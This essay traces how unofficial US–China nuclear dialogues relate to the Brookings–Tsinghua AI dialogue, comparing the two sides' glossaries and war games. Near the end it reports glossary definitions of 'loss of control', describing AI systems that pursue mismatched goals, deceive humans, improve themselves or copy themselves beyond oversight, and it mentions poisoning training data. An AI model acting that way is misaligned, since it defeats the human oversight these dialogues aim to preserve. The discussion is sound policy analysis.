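# From nuclear talks to AI talks: how unofficial US–China dialogue institutions and their veterans moved into artificial intelligence

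## The unofficial nuclear talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments have hardly ever held regular talks about nuclear weapons. Since 2004, retired officers, former diplomats, weapons scientists and think-tank analysts from the two countries have done most of the talking instead, usually in Beijing or Hawaii. From 2019, some of the same institutions and people also took part in unofficial talks about artificial intelligence. Most of the nuclear dialogues kept to their old subject, however, and some of the leading AI dialogues had founders with no record in nuclear talks, so any move from nuclear talks to AI has to be checked case by case.

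### Official, unofficial and in between

Diplomats classify such talks by who attends and in what role. Track I means official talks between governments. Track II means unofficial talks between experts and former officials, who speak for themselves and whose governments can disown the results. Track 1.5 talks are also unofficial, but serving officials attend in a private capacity. Santoro and Gromoll (2020) define the terms in about the same way in *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China*, though they concede that people often disagree over the labels. Both sides know that a Chinese officer on active duty who attends "privately" is still an officer, and that is much of the reason for inviting him.

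Unofficial talks let participants speak more candidly, and sometimes they attract people who would not attend an official meeting. Beijing once declined a US offer of an official technical briefing on THAAD, a missile defence system bound for South Korea. A briefing on the same system went ahead at a Track 1.5 round, where, as Santoro and Gromoll recall, the Chinese participants asked questions so specific that they had probably studied the subject beforehand. A scholar can listen to a briefing without entering a negotiation, as a government does in a small way when it accepts an official one. Deniability also gives some protection against the reactions of third parties. Chinese participants who had avoided an exercise about the collapse of the North Korean regime later explained that Beijing would be in trouble if Pyongyang learned that China was discussing such a thing with Americans.

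The drawback of unofficial talks is that nothing said in them binds anyone. In a Reuters report carried by Dawn, *US, China hold first informal nuclear talks in 5 years, eyeing Taiwan* (2024), a State Department spokesperson said such talks could be "beneficial" but cannot replace negotiations in which people speak with authority about matters that Chinese officials compartmentalize.

The American organisers consulted the Departments of State and Defense before each round about timing, substance and the messages Washington wanted to send, and briefed them afterwards. They also wrote reports for the agency that funded the talks. Less is known about how results reach the Chinese government. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki, 2024) reports that after a round in 2024, someone summarised the Chinese experts' opinions and passed them up to senior officials.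 Kulacki works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and has long dealt with these experts.

### The Pacific Forum series

The best-documented of the nuclear dialogues began in Beijing in April 2004. The Pentagon wanted what Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld came to call "demystification", and it had no official channel for this. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran the first rounds. Pacific Forum, a foreign policy institute in Honolulu, then took over with the Naval Postgraduate School, the US Navy's graduate university. Their Chinese partners were the China Foundation for International and Strategic Studies (CFISS), a think tank affiliated with the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), affiliated with the Foreign Ministry.

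The American side was also fairly close to its government. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, part of the Pentagon, paid for nearly everything. *Taking Stock* (Roberts 2020) puts the cost at about $5 million over fifteen years for 22 meetings, half in Beijing and half in Hawaii. Brad Roberts had been a Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy and had briefly co-organised the series; his volume came out of a joint workshop with CACDA. Other channels included a committee of the US National Academies, the country's main scientific advisory body, which had met a group of Chinese scientists since 1988, and an arms control conference that a graduate institute in Monterey, California, hosted from 1998 to 2016 with State Department money.

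Yao Yunzhu, a retired PLA major general who contributed a Chinese account to Roberts's volume, counts 29 participants at the first Beijing meeting and more than 80 after an upgrade in 2009. By then the Chinese team included officers from the General Staff and the military academies, diplomats, nuclear scientists and university researchers. The American team included officials from the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, former four-star commanders, and people who had negotiated arms control with Russia. The Americans most wanted to meet officers from the PLA's missile force, who skipped the early rounds and were the last to join. Around 2009 these officers began to sit against the back wall, rarely speaking. They later moved to the table and gave papers, but none attended the last Hawaii round, in 2019.

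Either side could keep a subject off the agenda, and at first the Chinese excluded escalation and crisis management. They eventually agreed to study a nuclear crisis in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through a scenario move by move. Both sides thought people would speak more freely if the scenario used invented countries, or India and Pakistan. Early rounds consisted of formal papers followed by questions. Between rounds, the Pentagon agency supported analysis of topics that had come up, so that the Americans could bring something new to the next meeting. Roberts thinks the series lost momentum partly because that analysis stopped.

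Participants spent much of the early talks defining terms. To Chinese participants, "deterrence" suggested blackmail. They took "strategic stability" to cover the whole relationship between the two powers, including room for China's rise, whereas the Americans meant only that neither side sees a gain in using nuclear weapons or in racing to build more. Santoro and Gromoll estimate that reaching a common understanding of such basic terms took four to five years, though the effort paid off in places. At one round, the Americans learned that Chinese participants expected an early strike on American satellites to calm a conflict, because US forces depend on satellites and would have to back off without them. The Americans replied that such a strike could even warrant a nuclear response, and the Chinese side seemed incredulous. Discovering this misjudgement pushed both sides to take space and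 cyber weapons more seriously.

The organisers called the series a "mixed success". The Americans saw it mainly as preparation for official (Track I) talks on nuclear weapons, but it never led to them. Beijing feared that official talks would bring demands for information about its forces, and after many American requests its experts began to argue that a working Track 1.5 made official talks unnecessary. Santoro and Gromoll credit the series with much better mutual understanding and a community of strategists who know one another. Roberts says the process exceeded expectations. Lewis Dunn, a former US arms control official writing in the same volume, complains that the meetings could not build on one another and kept repeating the same grievances.

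All of these judges took part in the talks they were judging, and the agency that funded the dialogue also sponsored Santoro and Gromoll's review. Santoro sounded less sure in *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues* (2022), where he calls the question of whether the talks ever moved decision-makers unanswerable. That may be too strong, because there is one fairly clear test, on the question that mattered most to the organisers. The Chinese experts came to favour accepting Washington's invitation to official talks, apparently unanimously, but Roberts reports that the Party leadership, to which they had access, rejected their advice. He adds that Washington did not adapt its own policy to what it learned either.

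The Chinese side did not hold the Beijing meeting due in 2018. Yao attributes this to new US sanctions on the PLA's equipment department and its head, and adds that Chinese participants had trouble with visas and at American airports. In the Americans' view, participants were becoming less senior, each meeting produced fewer insights, and Beijing was using the unofficial talks as a substitute for official ones. The Pentagon agency withdrew its support in 2019 and formally closed the series in March 2020.

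### Shanghai and the suspension of July 2024

In-person talks resumed in March 2024, this time as Track II, over two days in a Shanghai hotel. Santoro organised the American side, about half a dozen former officials and scholars. Hu Side, a former director of China's nuclear weapons laboratory, led 17 Chinese participants. The Chinese side insisted on a 90-minute session for young scholars, to which the Americans initially objected. Santoro told Reuters, in a report carried by Dawn, that his counterparts had offered reassurances that China would not use nuclear weapons first, even in a war over Taiwan, and did not want to match the American arsenal. By his account, they also said that nothing had changed and that the Americans were exaggerating.

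Liu Chong, one of the Chinese participants, came away with a gloomier impression. He directs a security institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, and sits on CACDA's council. He published his account in a Chinese journal in September 2024, and the newsletter editor Thomas carried it in English in *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*. Liu argues that the two sides no longer agreed on points they had once settled. In earlier rounds, he writes, American scholars had acknowledged that the United States was vulnerable to Chinese retaliation and could live with it, although Washington would never say so in public. In Shanghai, a well-known American scholar narrowed this, saying that the United States could accept retaliation with a few warheads, but not with dozens or hundreds, which would threaten its existence.

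Liu argues that this makes sense only if Washington wants to keep the option of striking first. In his view, a larger Chinese force that could better survive an attack would weaken the American motive for attacking without making a Chinese first strike more likely, so both countries should be safer. But his argument takes China's intentions for granted, and the Americans doubt them. The Pentagon estimated at the time that China had 500 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Liu does not explain how he can defend growth on that scale and still hold that "nothing has changed", and the two positions are hard to reconcile. He also says the two sides disagreed sharply about how artificial intelligence, hypersonic weapons and other new technologies affect stability, though they agreed that these could speed up a crisis.

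Official talks had meanwhile resumed and then stopped again. American and Chinese arms control officials met in Washington on 6 November 2023, their first such meeting in nearly five years, according to *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks* (Kuramitsu, 2023). The Americans proposed notifications of missile launches, a crisis hotline and ways to avoid clashes in space. On 17 July 2024 Lin Jian, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman, announced that Beijing would hold off on another round because of continuing US arms sales to Taiwan. The State Department replied that linking the two issues "undermines strategic stability".

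The dates suggest that Taiwan was not the whole reason. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) lists four packages that Washington had approved since December 2023, worth a little over $1 billion in total, with nearly two thirds of that from June 2024. But *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu 2024) reports that by mid-May a senior US official had already told the Senate that China had declined a follow-up meeting and had given no substantive answer to the proposals. The smaller early packages and a $2 billion military financing appropriation in April could still have contributed to that refusal. Kulacki points to a longer list of grievances, including tariffs and technology controls, and infers that the pessimistic reports from Shanghai very likely played a part in the decision. An arms sale to Taiwan had disrupted official talks before.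 The two defence ministries held a seminar on nuclear issues in April 2008, but the sale led to the postponement of the second, which never took place. Arms sales caused indignation in the unofficial talks too, but for most of the series' life the meetings went ahead without much delay.

### Three deadlocks

The nuclear talks had three lasting deadlocks, disagreements that recurred from round to round and blocked further steps. All three arose because China has a much smaller arsenal than the United States and wants to be certain that enough of it would survive an attack to strike back.

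China pledges never to use nuclear weapons first, and its delegates kept pressing the United States to make the same no-first-use pledge. They reasoned that an American pledge would remove the nuclear threat from a conventional war over Taiwan or Korea and offer some protection to a small retaliatory force. The Americans replied that such a pledge would add little to stability because nobody could verify it, and that it would frighten Japan and South Korea, which rely on US nuclear protection and might build their own nuclear weapons without it. Santoro and Gromoll suspect that Beijing's real aim is to weaken those alliances. They also find the Chinese position muddled, arguing that a country that trusted an American pledge would need no means of retaliation. That argument seems weak, since a country can want a pledge and also want insurance in case it fails. Chinese participants disagreed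 in front of the Americans about whether China's own pledge would hold if conventional strikes were destroying its missiles. The two sides also differ on what they agreed. Yao records a shared understanding that the United States would use nuclear weapons only as a last resort, while Santoro and Gromoll record American delegates explaining that US policy did not go that far.

China declines to say how many nuclear weapons it has or how many it plans to build. In the Chinese view, a force that must survive a first strike is safer if the attacker does not know how many targets there are. One participant compared the American requests for transparency to a house guest asking to see the bedroom and look in the closets. The Americans held that secrecy makes planners assume the worst, and noted that even the Soviet Union had accepted intrusive inspections. The Chinese replied that the Soviet Union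 could accept them because it had as many weapons as the United States. The underlying dispute was about sequence. The Americans wanted to start with small working-level measures from which trust might grow, while the Chinese wanted trust between leaders first. Roberts reports that the Chinese cited their experience with exchanges between the two countries' weapons laboratories in the 1990s, which ended in a congressional report accusing China of espionage. The two sides moved little, though in the later years several Chinese participants hinted that verification within a narrow negotiated agreement might be easier to accept than general openness.

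Chinese participants raised concerns about American missile defence at nearly every meeting. Washington said that its defences against long-range missiles were meant for North Korea and Iran and could not stop a large attack by Russia or China. This did not reassure Chinese analysts, because China plans only to retaliate with whatever missiles survive an attack, and even a modest defence might intercept a handful. They added that intentions change faster than hardware, that the United States could expand its systems quickly, and that the THAAD radar in South Korea could give early warning of Chinese launches. The American side answered that THAAD was too technically limited to threaten China's deterrent, that regional defences protected allies and US forces against missiles from any country, and that Beijing could reduce the need for them by restraining North Korea. Congress then removed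 the word "limited" from the law that set the goal for national missile defence, which Chinese experts read as the end of a long-standing assurance. They proposed a cap on how effective the defences could become, which Washington showed little interest in accepting, and warned that China might otherwise build a larger arsenal.

### What would count as carry-over

Carry-over from the nuclear talks to the AI talks can involve people, organisations or working methods, and any one of these can carry over without the others. For example, a retired general can join an AI dialogue run by a body that never worked on nuclear issues, and a nuclear think tank can hire an entirely new staff for its AI work.

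People are the easiest kind of carry-over to trace, because their names can be checked against the records of both the nuclear and the AI talks. But an affiliation alone proves little. By 2020 Yao Yunzhu sat on the academic committee of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing (Tsinghua CISS), which became the Chinese partner of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, in a dialogue on AI. This is a good lead, but she would count as carry-over only if she attended the AI meetings, and showing that her presence mattered would require evidence of what she did there. Some overlap is also explained by a shortage of experts. Roberts notes that the American pool did not grow in fifteen years and that few people in it could discuss space or cyber weapons in relation to China. With so few available, the same people will appear in the next strategic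 dialogue whether or not anyone planned it.

An organisation connects the nuclear talks to the AI talks only if it convened or paid for both, and the evidence is stronger if the same programme within it did so. A shared name alone is weak evidence, particularly for large think tanks with dozens of projects.

Working methods are the hardest to trace. If an AI dialogue began by compiling a glossary of terms in English and Chinese, the idea could have come from several earlier efforts. The Pacific Forum series spent years on definitions, but Santoro also describes a bilingual glossary that the National Academies committee and its Chinese counterparts published in 2008, and another that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council compiled under Chinese leadership. The participants might also have thought of it themselves, since people who work in two languages tend to discover that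 they need a glossary. Showing that the idea came from an earlier effort would require evidence beyond resemblance, such as a participant's account of its origin or a document that cites the earlier practice. The same caution applies to any deadlock in the AI talks, because two governments with unchanged interests can repeat a quarrel without their experts carrying it over.

Accounts differ on whether the nuclear talks had begun to cover AI. Yao lists it among the emerging technologies on the agenda after 2009. Li Bin, a Tsinghua professor and arms control physicist writing in the same volume, says that missile defence was the only new technology that came up often, and that the others, including AI, "received little or no attention". Both could be right if AI was on the agenda but seldom discussed.

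## The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue on AI and security

In October 2019, the year of the last Pacific Forum round in Hawaii, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua CISS brought American and Chinese experts together in Beijing to discuss artificial intelligence in weapons. The meetings continued through a pandemic and two changes of American administration, and there had been fourteen rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays by the Chinese team.

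Like the nuclear talks, the dialogue brings together former officials and retired officers who meet behind closed doors, tell their governments about the meetings afterwards, and spend years on definitions. Most of these similarities are weak evidence that the dialogue grew out of the nuclear talks, but a participant has named a nuclear source for one of its methods, the glossary.

### Founders, hosts and money

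The founders were Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister who chaired Tsinghua CISS, and John Allen, a retired US Marine general who was then president of Brookings. People involved in the dialogue give different accounts of how it began. Chris Meserole, who helped set it up at Brookings, dates it to about 2018 in *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a Brookings public event. By then AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, had convinced many people that AI was advancing very fast. People in both capitals were talking about an arms race but hardly talking to each other. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, begins her account in July 2019, when the centre held a session on AI at a forum in Beijing and people from Brookings approached Fu afterwards to propose a dialogue. Andrew Forrest, whose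 Minderoo Foundation in Australia helps pay for the meetings, traces them to a conversation he had with "a very senior leader". The three accounts are compatible, and none of them begins with a nuclear dialogue.

Judging by the organisers' own accounts, neither host had run nuclear talks between the two countries before. The founders' 2020 essays and the 2025 panel mention none, and neither does *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024), a short history of the project by two Tsinghua researchers. These omissions are not conclusive, because Brookings is a large institution and people do not list everything their employer has done. But the panellists had good reason to mention any such talks. Meserole and Xiao both cited nuclear precedents for their work, and both chose precedents from outside their own institutions. These sources therefore give no evidence that the AI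 dialogue grew out of earlier nuclear talks at either institution.

Meserole took the history of nuclear non-proliferation as his precedent. He thinks AI is very unlike nuclear weapons in most ways, but he observed that useful nuclear norms had formed between two powers before spreading to others, and he hoped that Washington and Beijing could do the same for AI. R. David Edelman, another American participant, made a similar comparison in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), recalling that the United States and the Soviet Union had managed to discuss vital security interests during the Cold War. Both men drew on US–Soviet history, and neither mentioned the fifteen years of unofficial nuclear talks with China, which would have been the closer model and perhaps the less encouraging one.

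The dialogue was privately funded by the Minderoo foundation and the Berggruen Institute, an American research institute, whereas the Pacific Forum series depended on Pentagon money. Xiao and Zhu report that both host think tanks still kept their governments informed by inviting official observers and submitting summary reports to government departments. The hosts call the dialogue Track II, though any round that serving officials attended as observers would be close to Track 1.5.

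The second round took place in Munich in February 2020, and the third was held online that October because of the pandemic. Meserole thinks the online rounds worked because people had already had dinner together. Xiao and Zhu say the teams kept up two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst, and that they held the in-person meetings in third countries. The Chinese participants therefore also avoided the American visas and airport checks that had caused trouble in the nuclear series. The tenth round, in Bali in June 2024, drew more than 30 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the Tenth Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The teams then met in Venice, Munich, Dubai and again in Munich. The last of these meetings drew more than 40 people, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the XIV Round* (2026).

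By the beginning of 2025 Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, had led the American delegation for about two years, and Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, spoke for the project alongside him. The leading figures on the Chinese side were Xiao and Da Wei, the director of Tsinghua CISS. Fu was still involved in February 2025, when she and Cecilia Rouse, the president of Brookings, gave speeches at the twelfth round, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025).

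### The limits that Fu and Allen proposed

The participants kept the first three rounds confidential. Then, in December 2020, the founders published a pair of essays under the title *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen 2020). According to Allen's essay, the teams had discussed whether some targets should be off limits to weapons that use AI, whether some regions should be free of them, and how much human oversight it would take to keep them from escalating a conflict. They had also discussed whether to limit the data that militaries use to train these weapons, and whether countries should promise not to corrupt each other's data. An attacker who tampered with training data could, for example, lead a system to mistake civilian targets for military ones. Finally, the teams had considered what part the two countries should play in building international norms.

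Allen reports that both teams affirmed that AI weapons should comply with international law, particularly the rules on sparing civilians and avoiding disproportionate harm, and should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. They also agreed that the talks should continue. Both teams worried that machine-learning systems fail in unexpected ways, and wanted more testing and more research into systems whose decisions people can understand.

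Fu was more specific. She thought a worldwide ban on AI weapons was out of reach and their military use was "all but inevitable", so she looked for ways to bring them under existing law. She argued that countries should limit the damage an AI strike can do, set a minimum level of human involvement, and hold training data to standards for lawful collection, quantity and accurate labelling. Her team also proposed grading weapons by autonomy on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, much as engineers grade self-driving cars. This would make it easier to specify what a human has to do at each level.

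In a passage on what both sides had agreed, Fu also writes that countries should prohibit decision aids that are "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". She argues earlier that machines cannot reflect human capacities such as responsibility, so taken literally this would ban every existing decision aid. Allen's list of shared conclusions includes no such ban. Perhaps Fu meant something looser, or the Chinese team mistook American sympathy for agreement. The nuclear talks had produced a similar mismatch over nuclear weapons as a last resort.

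Neither essay explains how one country would check whether the other was keeping to any of this, or discusses AI in the control of nuclear weapons. Allen mentions nuclear arsenals only as a warning about what the Soviet and American arms race had led to.

More than three years later, a few weeks before the first official talks on AI in Geneva, the American side published a second list of agreements in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. The first two points, on international law and human oversight, repeat Allen's almost word for word. The third point, which was new, was that humans, not AI, must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi affirmed this principle in November 2024. The fourth was that the teams needed a glossary. The list omits the more concrete ideas from 2020, which were AI-free zones, off-limits data and the five grades of autonomy.

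According to Xiao and Zhu, the teams had worked on confidence-building measures for military AI, but the experts acknowledged that declining trust, military confrontation and competition over technology made such measures uncertain. Xiao said in 2025 that each new round of sanctions made the conversation harder. She believed that the dialogue had met its original aims of mutual understanding and a channel of communication, but conceded that political tension had limited its progress.

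### Memos and war games

Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. He worried that if planners in either country believed the other side did not understand these failures, they would expect it to rush unsafe weapons into service and be tempted to cut corners themselves. A competent memo from the other side would remove that excuse. Meserole says the memos helped participants argue against hasty deployment, but he gives no example of a decision that changed.

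The teams had few real uses of military AI to discuss, so they invented scenarios. Xiao and Zhu list scenarios about lethal and non-lethal autonomous weapons, autonomous systems in space and the deep sea, and large AI models that advise commanders in battle. Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs the war-gaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, wrote many of the American ones. She began with short hypotheticals and later moved on to games. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. Typically an AI error or accident threatened to escalate a conventional war, and she made sure nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. The two teams took turns supplying scenarios, and Schneider found that each team's choice of subject showed what it feared most.

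The Pacific Forum series had used a similar device in its crisis exercise, but none of the participants credits the nuclear talks with the idea, and a professional war-gamer could easily have thought of it without them. In the early nuclear rounds, the Chinese side kept escalation and crisis management off the agenda altogether. In the AI dialogue, Schneider recalls, her first set of scenarios already included AI and nuclear use. She had wondered whether the group was ready for that, and it was. Fifteen years of nuclear dialogue may have made such conversations more normal, but the framing probably helped too. An exercise about a malfunctioning machine, unlike one about a deliberate nuclear threat, does not commit anyone to a position on doctrine.

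### The nuclear glossary of 2008

Schneider's scenarios were meant to get people away from their scripts. The glossary addressed a simpler problem: the two teams meant different things by the same words. The committee of the US National Academies that had met Chinese weapons scientists since 1988 had run into this long before. It had good interpreters and long friendships to rely on, but still found that people attached different meanings to correctly translated terms.

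In April 2006 the two groups decided that a joint glossary was feasible. The Chinese scientists drew up a first list of terms, and the working groups revised it by e-mail and at meetings in September 2006, March 2007 and, finally, November 2007. The finished glossary, the National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary*, came out in 2008 with about 1,000 terms. The US Department of Energy paid for the American share of the work.

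For most terms, the glossary gave only the English and Chinese equivalents side by side. The plan was to define only about 100. Where a word in one language could correspond to several things in the other, the glossary gave a common definition in both languages. Some terms had more than one meaning within a single language, depending on whether a soldier or a diplomat was using them. For these, the glossary often gave one agreed translation and listed the different interpretations. Definitions came from international documents first, then government documents, then reference works.

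Agreeing on definitions was slow work. Physics Today's *US, China settle on nuclear terms* (2009) reports that "nuclear weapon" alone required four. The hardest term was "assassin's mace", which American analysts use for a supposed Chinese plan to defeat a stronger enemy with a sudden technological blow. The Chinese scientists dismissed it as American jargon and wanted to leave it out, until the Americans pointed out that former president Jiang Zemin had used it in a speech. The published definition describes a metal weapon thrown unexpectedly at an opponent and, as a metaphor, a special skill for a critical moment. It does not mention Taiwan, which was the reason American analysts cared about the phrase.

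The National Academies say this work led to the glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council compiled for a treaty conference in 2015. The Academies are not an independent source, since they produced the earlier glossary, but the order of events is consistent with their claim.

### How far the AI glossary descends from it

At the 2025 event, Xiao named the five governments' nuclear glossary as a precedent. She dated it to 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions, and said it had encouraged her team to think that if the nuclear powers could agree on such sensitive terms, American and Chinese experts could do the same for AI. By this participant's account, the AI glossary borrowed a working method from nuclear diplomacy. If the National Academies are right about the effect of their own glossary, unofficial nuclear talks contributed to the official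 nuclear glossary, which in turn encouraged the unofficial work on AI.

The link to this precedent is weak, though, because Xiao spoke after the fact and described encouragement more than instruction. The Americans explain the glossary without mentioning any precedent. In Kahl's account, participants noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions, which kept them from understanding each other precisely. Both accounts can be true, since the participants could have noticed the need themselves and then been encouraged by others who had already met it.

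At least on the Chinese side, veterans of the nuclear glossary did not carry the method over to AI. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists the fourteen members of its glossary group, who include university researchers, retired officers and professors at a military university. None of them was on the 2008 nuclear glossary's teams or among its reviewers. The Brookings glossary credits "the U.S. experts" without naming them, so they cannot be checked in the same way. Two people who worked on the 2008 glossary remained in nuclear affairs. Hu Side, a member of the Chinese team, led the Chinese side at the Shanghai nuclear talks in 2024, and Brad Roberts, one of the American reviewers, later edited the volume on the Pacific Forum series.

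### Why there are two AI glossaries

The AI teams' most important departure from the earlier model was to produce two glossaries, one American and one Chinese. The nuclear scientists had produced a single book with common definitions. *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use* (Xu, 2025), a report on the 2025 event in the state newspaper China Daily, calls the result a "shared glossary", which is misleading because the two documents share a list of entries but very few definitions.

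Brookings published the American glossary, *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, on 30 August 2024. According to its introduction, the purpose was for each side to know exactly what the other means. The teams preferred to compare definitions that their governments' agencies had already published, rather than settle for what Brookings had earlier called the "lowest common denominator", a definition weak enough for both to sign. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the dialogue through the terminology group in 2023, told the event that the work was about "understanding why we define things differently".

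Another reason was probably that defining a weapon also indicates which weapons a future agreement would cover, so two teams that settled on one definition of "autonomous weapon" would have gone some way towards negotiating a treaty without any authority to do so. The nuclear scientists had an easier task because governments had been signing nuclear treaties for decades, and they could borrow the agreed language. The AI teams had much less agreed language to use. The Americans relied heavily on Pentagon directives and dictionaries, and the Chinese on military reference works, national technical standards and a paper that their government had submitted to the United Nations. Neither glossary is official, and the American authors say that government policy will supersede their definitions.

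In April 2024 Xiao and Zhu wrote that the terminology group had reached "consensus on 25 terms". They probably meant that the teams had agreed on which terms to define, and perhaps that each understood the other's definitions. They cannot have meant 25 shared definitions, since the glossaries published four months later define almost everything differently. Both glossaries have 26 entries under the same five headings and in the same order, from weapons and unmanned platforms through AI technologies and military command to the relationship between humans and machines, so the list was evidently negotiated. Some entries have no good counterpart on the other side. The Chinese authors note that "decision point", an American planning term, has only a rough equivalent in Chinese usage, and they offer their word for a commander's decision instead.

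Agreeing on a list of terms achieves less than agreeing on definitions, but it is still useful. Each team had to define terms it might have preferred to leave vague, and readers who weren't at the meetings can now see where the definitions differ.

### Autonomy and intelligence

Xiao and Zhu report one disagreement that the terminology group could not resolve, over how to distinguish "autonomy" from "intelligence". They attribute it to the complexity of the technology without explaining further, but the glossaries make the source of the disagreement fairly clear.

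The Americans start from autonomy, which they define as a system's ability to reach goals with little or no human supervision in complex, unpredictable surroundings. They had no Pentagon definition of "intelligent weapons" to offer, so they borrowed one from a US standards agency's framework for unmanned systems. The framework defines intelligence as the possession and use of autonomous capability, which it measures by the difficulty of the mission, the difficulty of the environment and the degree of independence from humans. Under this definition, a drone's intelligence is hardly separate from its ability to act by itself.

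The Chinese experts define an intelligent weapon by its technology, as one whose AI, sensors and automation give it some ability to recognise, track and attack targets. They treat autonomy as one of the capabilities that intelligence makes possible, in varying degrees. They add that machine intelligence extends human abilities, and that people should remain able to intervene when a weapon becomes highly autonomous. "Intelligent" is also a politically important word in China, where Xi has called for the "intelligentization" of the armed forces, so Chinese experts could hardly accept it as another name for autonomy.

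Autonomy and intelligence need separate words because a weapon can have one without the other. A naval mine that explodes when a ship passes acts without a human, but nobody would call it intelligent. A missile that uses AI to recognise a target selected by an officer may be quite intelligent, but the officer decided what to attack. An agreement that limited intelligence would be much harder for an outsider to check than one that limited autonomy, because it would cover the software inside a weapon rather than what the weapon may do without a person.

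The definitions of autonomous weapons are even further apart. The Americans use the Pentagon's, which covers any weapon that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. The Chinese entry quotes the Chinese government's paper to the United Nations but does not really define the term. The paper divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones and warns that general bans could harm countries' legitimate defence. As the paper is worded, a weapon is apparently unacceptable only if it meets all five conditions: it is lethal, operates without any human control for its whole mission, is impossible to stop, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that go beyond human expectations.

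The American definition counts a drone that picks and attacks its own targets as an autonomous weapon, even if its operator can call it back. The Chinese definition puts the same drone outside the unacceptable class because someone can stop it. A ban on the unacceptable class would therefore cover few weapons, since few commanders want one they cannot switch off. The two governments could sign a statement against "unacceptable autonomous weapons" and still agree on very little. The parallel glossaries at least let them see this difference before they sign.

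### One term, two definitions

"Meaningful human control" is a good test because both teams said they wanted humans in control and neither was defending an official phrase. The Pentagon's directive uses "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead, and the Americans took their definition of meaningful human control from a primer by the scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre. The Chinese authors say it is not an official military term and offer their own understanding of it.

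| | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| What people must do | Make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons | Confirm the machine's work at critical points: verifying the target, aiming, and just before the strike |
| What they must know | Enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to ensure that the action is lawful | No stated requirement |
| What must happen beforehand | Design and testing of the weapon, and proper training of its operators | No stated requirement |
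| What the definition rules out | Use without effective control | Relying only on the judgement of sensors or of the weapon itself |

The American definition concerns the quality of a decision and the preparation behind it, while the Chinese one concerns when a human has to step in. A well-informed commander might launch a thoroughly tested weapon into an area where she knows there are only enemy tanks, leaving the weapon to choose among them an hour later. This could satisfy the American definition but not the Chinese one, because nobody confirmed the target before the strike. A tired operator who presses "confirm" three times but cannot judge what is on the screen would satisfy the Chinese wording but not the American definition.

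The Chinese definition of this term is therefore stricter in one respect, which a reader of the entry on autonomous weapons would not expect. Neither side's definition is better in every respect, so a sensible rule would combine them, but the teams had decided not to write common rules.

The entries on transparency also differ. Both teams describe it as making an AI system's workings understandable to the people concerned, but the Chinese team adds that it must not harm national interests. This proviso may be routine, since the subject is algorithms and data, but it recalls the Chinese position on counting nuclear warheads.

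### From weapons to loss of control

The agenda broadened after the first glossaries. The first session of the Venice round in October 2024 covered the risks of advanced AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Organizes the 11th Round of the U.S.-China Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) reports that in Munich in February 2025 the two sides proposed 20 terms for such risks and each defined nine of them. Brookings added nine terms to its own glossary a month later.

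One of these terms was "strategic stability," which participants in the nuclear talks had discussed for years. The Americans in those talks had applied it only to nuclear weapons. The American AI experts now define it as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using any military force. This is considerably broader than the old American usage, but still narrower than the old Chinese one. The experts do not say why they broadened it, but one reason may be that most of the dialogue's scenarios involve AI fighting in conventional wars.

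In January 2026 the Americans added the term "loss of control". They define it as a context in which humans cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for instance because its goals do not match theirs or because it can deceive them, improve itself or copy itself. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) contains the Chinese definition, by Li Qiang, a scholar of military law. He found no established definition in Chinese writing on AI and built one from the ordinary meaning of control. He proposes that an AI system is out of control if it fails to operate as humans intended or if humans cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. He also includes cases in which terrorists use AI to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. As a possible standard, he points to the tests in international law for when a state controls an armed group.

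The first half of Li's definition would cover many ordinary malfunctions, and Americans would usually call the terrorist case misuse, since the AI may be doing exactly what its user wants. If the two governments promised to warn each other about any "loss of control", a Chinese official using Li's definition would have far more to report than an American one.

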